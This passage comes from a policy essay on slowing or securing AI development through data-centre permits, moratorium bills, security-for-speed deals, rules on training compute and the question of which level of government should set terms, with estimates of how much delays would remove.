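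The bill covers upgrades, so it would affect existing sites more than an ordinary permit does. It doesn't specify whether replacing old chips counts as an upgrade. If replacement counts, the country's computing capacity would stay near its current level. If not, an owner could double a site's output by installing chips that do twice as much work per watt. Either way, companies could keep training models on their existing computers.

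The bill would also produce little information about AI. The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data centre and could use inspections and subpoenas to check them. The reports would have to cover water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, among other things, but not the number of chips, the security of model weights or the models in training.

Halting half-built projects would be expensive. Builders have started on about 25 GW of the capacity due in 2027 in the leading states, judging by Barkin and colleagues' figures. If all of it had finished buildings but no chips, a one-year halt would cost the owners about $110 billion by the earlier estimates. The true cost would probably be lower, because many of the buildings are unfinished and owners of existing data centres could charge more.

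The main objection is the fear of falling behind China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue in their Carnegie Endowment paper that authoritarian governments would use a lead in AI for repression and military dominance. They also think a race led by such governments would be more likely to cause a catastrophic accident, because these governments tend to hide failures. To address this objection, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The ban would make it harder to move projects abroad, even to allies, but China could still use chips it makes itself.

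The bill has made little progress, and the Associated Press expected it to fail in both chambers (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by WRTV, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Brookings reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a national moratorium. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Although Democrats did well in November's elections, a new bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

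### Faster permits in return for security

Other proposals would reward secure sites instead of stopping construction. A government could create special compute zones, where developers get land, power and permits quickly, and admit only companies that accept its security terms. Suppose good security added 5%, or $1.25 billion, to the $25 billion cost of a 500 MW campus. If the zone let the campus open a year sooner, which is worth about $2.7 billion, the developer would still gain more than it spent on security.

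Congress has not created such zones. The Energy Department's programme for leasing federal land is similar, but the current order doesn't require the security and testing terms that Biden's order did. Britain's Data Centre Covenant comes closer, since security is one of the tests for a quicker grid connection, but it is too new to have results.

The main objection is that the reward lets developers build more computing capacity sooner. That suits a government that mainly fears theft by foreign spies, but people who think AI is advancing too fast would get better security for a technology that arrives earlier. As with Britain's AI Growth Zones, the offer is also worth less if developers can get power just as quickly elsewhere.

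The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to lead a consortium with industry that would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. This would make inspections more useful by letting an outsider confirm facts about how a company uses its chips, ideally without seeing its secrets. The technology is immature, so IFP also recommends test facilities, prizes and government research. It is too early to require the technology in permits, but officials could ask developers to leave room for monitoring equipment, which is probably cheaper to plan for than to add later.

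### Rules for training instead of buildings

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would rather regulate how companies train and release models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law instead. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or a release that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

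These ideas are an outline rather than a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The company has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that let construction continue, because Anthropic needs the new data centres.

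The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, has modelled several such measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is the source of the waiting-period estimates. The group prefers a cap on the share of computing power that a company may spend on making its AI more capable, with independent auditors checking the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a 15% cap starting in January 2027.

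| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one main training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | Very rapid progress as AI improves AI |

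The milestones differ and the estimates are very uncertain, but the first row is useful for judging site approvals. Putting off one training run for six weeks gains only a few days in this model, because the company's researchers keep working in the meantime, as they would if a new data centre opened six weeks late.

People who prefer rules for training point out that these rules cover computers already in use. They can also take effect within weeks, whereas refusing a permit today may take two years to reduce computing. Training rules can also avoid restricting useful services. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving up to 5% for capabilities. A construction pause would eventually limit all three uses together.

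The advantage of controlling sites is that they are hard to hide. Epoch AI can follow a gigawatt campus from satellite images, but it can't see how a company divides its computing between customers and research. Leicht (2026) says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs such as computing are popular because they are easy to measure, but that companies could game them fairly easily. For example, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model and count that work as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and have auditors check.

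Site permits could help those auditors by requiring accurate meters and chip counts. The auditors would then know how much computing power a company had at each campus, so it would be harder for the company to leave some out of its accounts.

### How much computing a delay removes

The three delayed projects in the October audit of local restrictions total 2.3 GW. The United States expects to add about 38 GW in 2027. If all 2.3 GW slipped out of that year, the loss would be

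2.3 ÷ 38 ≈ 6%

of the year's additions, or about three weeks of building at that pace. The share of all computing is smaller. The 50 GW that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the world to add in 2027 is roughly as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024. Those two amounts alone come to 100 GW, without counting 2025 and 2026, so 2.3 GW is less than 2.3% of world capacity. Its share of the computers suited to AI would be larger, because many older data centres do other work.

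State pauses could have a greater effect in 2028. If all 24 GW in the states most likely to pause were delayed, the country would lose almost 40% of that year's planned additions, or four to five months of building. As explained earlier, far less than that is likely to be delayed.

Losing three weeks of construction would probably delay AI progress by less than three weeks. The owner of a delayed building can send its chips to another, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips may replace buildings and power as the main shortage in 2027–28. If so, a missing building would remove little computing, because there would not be enough chips to fill every building anyway. IFP expects the largest groups of chips to need about 5 GW by 2030 and to be spread over several linked data centres, so a developer that loses one site could add capacity at another. Researchers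 also keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

Companies can also protect their research from a shortage. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% for customers. If it had 6% less computing than planned, it could take the whole loss from its customers and leave research untouched, but investors might not allow that. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect slower construction to let companies concentrate on useful applications. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A company under pressure to earn more might cut research first, in which case a construction delay would slow AI more than the lost computing suggests.

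A lasting increase in approval times across the whole country could also slow AI far more than a handful of one-off local pauses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes companies expanding their computing power about tenfold at a time and deciding after each step whether to continue. If each step took two years, computing power would grow about 316-fold in five years. If slower permits added six months to each step, it would grow 100-fold. Companies can reduce the difference by starting the next site before they finish the last.

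### Which level of government should set the terms

County officials know the local roads, the water supply and who lives near the site, but they are unlikely to know how to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service or how to tell whether a training run is dangerous. The county would also struggle to hire people with that expertise.

States have more expertise and legal power, and they can regulate AI companies directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Because the law applies to the developer, it can cover a model trained in a data centre in Texas, which a Californian building permit cannot. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) covers the Act's first year.

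The federal government is best placed to set security terms, because it has the intelligence agencies, CAISI's testers and control over exports. But federal policy can change with each president, as the fate of Biden's order shows. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and would let federal law override states only on narrow points.

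A sensible arrangement would have a federal body write the security standard and test companies against it, while the local permit required only a current certificate. County staff could then check the certificate without judging the security themselves. This would work only if certification were quick, because a backlog would leave finished buildings empty.

### Hiding one aim behind another

Officials who want to slow AI may be tempted to cite noise or water rather than AI itself, because planning law recognises those reasons. In the United States, conditions that require land or money must relate to the project's own effects, and in England conditions must be relevant to planning, so a condition openly aimed at AI would be harder to defend. Federal policy adds to the temptation, because Trump's order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal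 Register, 2025), called for a law that would override many state rules on AI but largely spare state laws on data centre infrastructure.

A state can sometimes restrict an industry for economic reasons even when federal law bars it from regulating that industry's safety. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but in 1976 California barred new plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. It defended the law on economic grounds, arguing that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted that reason and declined to look for the state's true motive. If Congress ever reserved AI safety to the federal government, a state could try the same defence for a pause on new data centres based on electricity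 costs.

If a council worried about AI safety refuses a data centre over noise, the refusal may survive in court but still fail in practice. The developer only has to fix the noise, for example by putting the generators in a soundproof building, and apply again. The council must then approve a project it still considers dangerous or invent another objection. It has also learned nothing about the models and done nothing to secure their weights. If residents discover the real aim, they may doubt the council's next genuine finding about noise or water.

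Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have been open about their purpose. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Bernie Sanders, describes a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Opponents can therefore dispute whether stopping construction would achieve that.

Governments can also use security as a cover for other aims. Biden's order would have let two departments exclude investors on national-security grounds, and a less scrupulous government could use such a power to favour its friends. Publishing the standard in advance, giving written reasons and allowing an appeal would make this harder. Officials could keep sensitive details from the public while still letting an independent judge see them.
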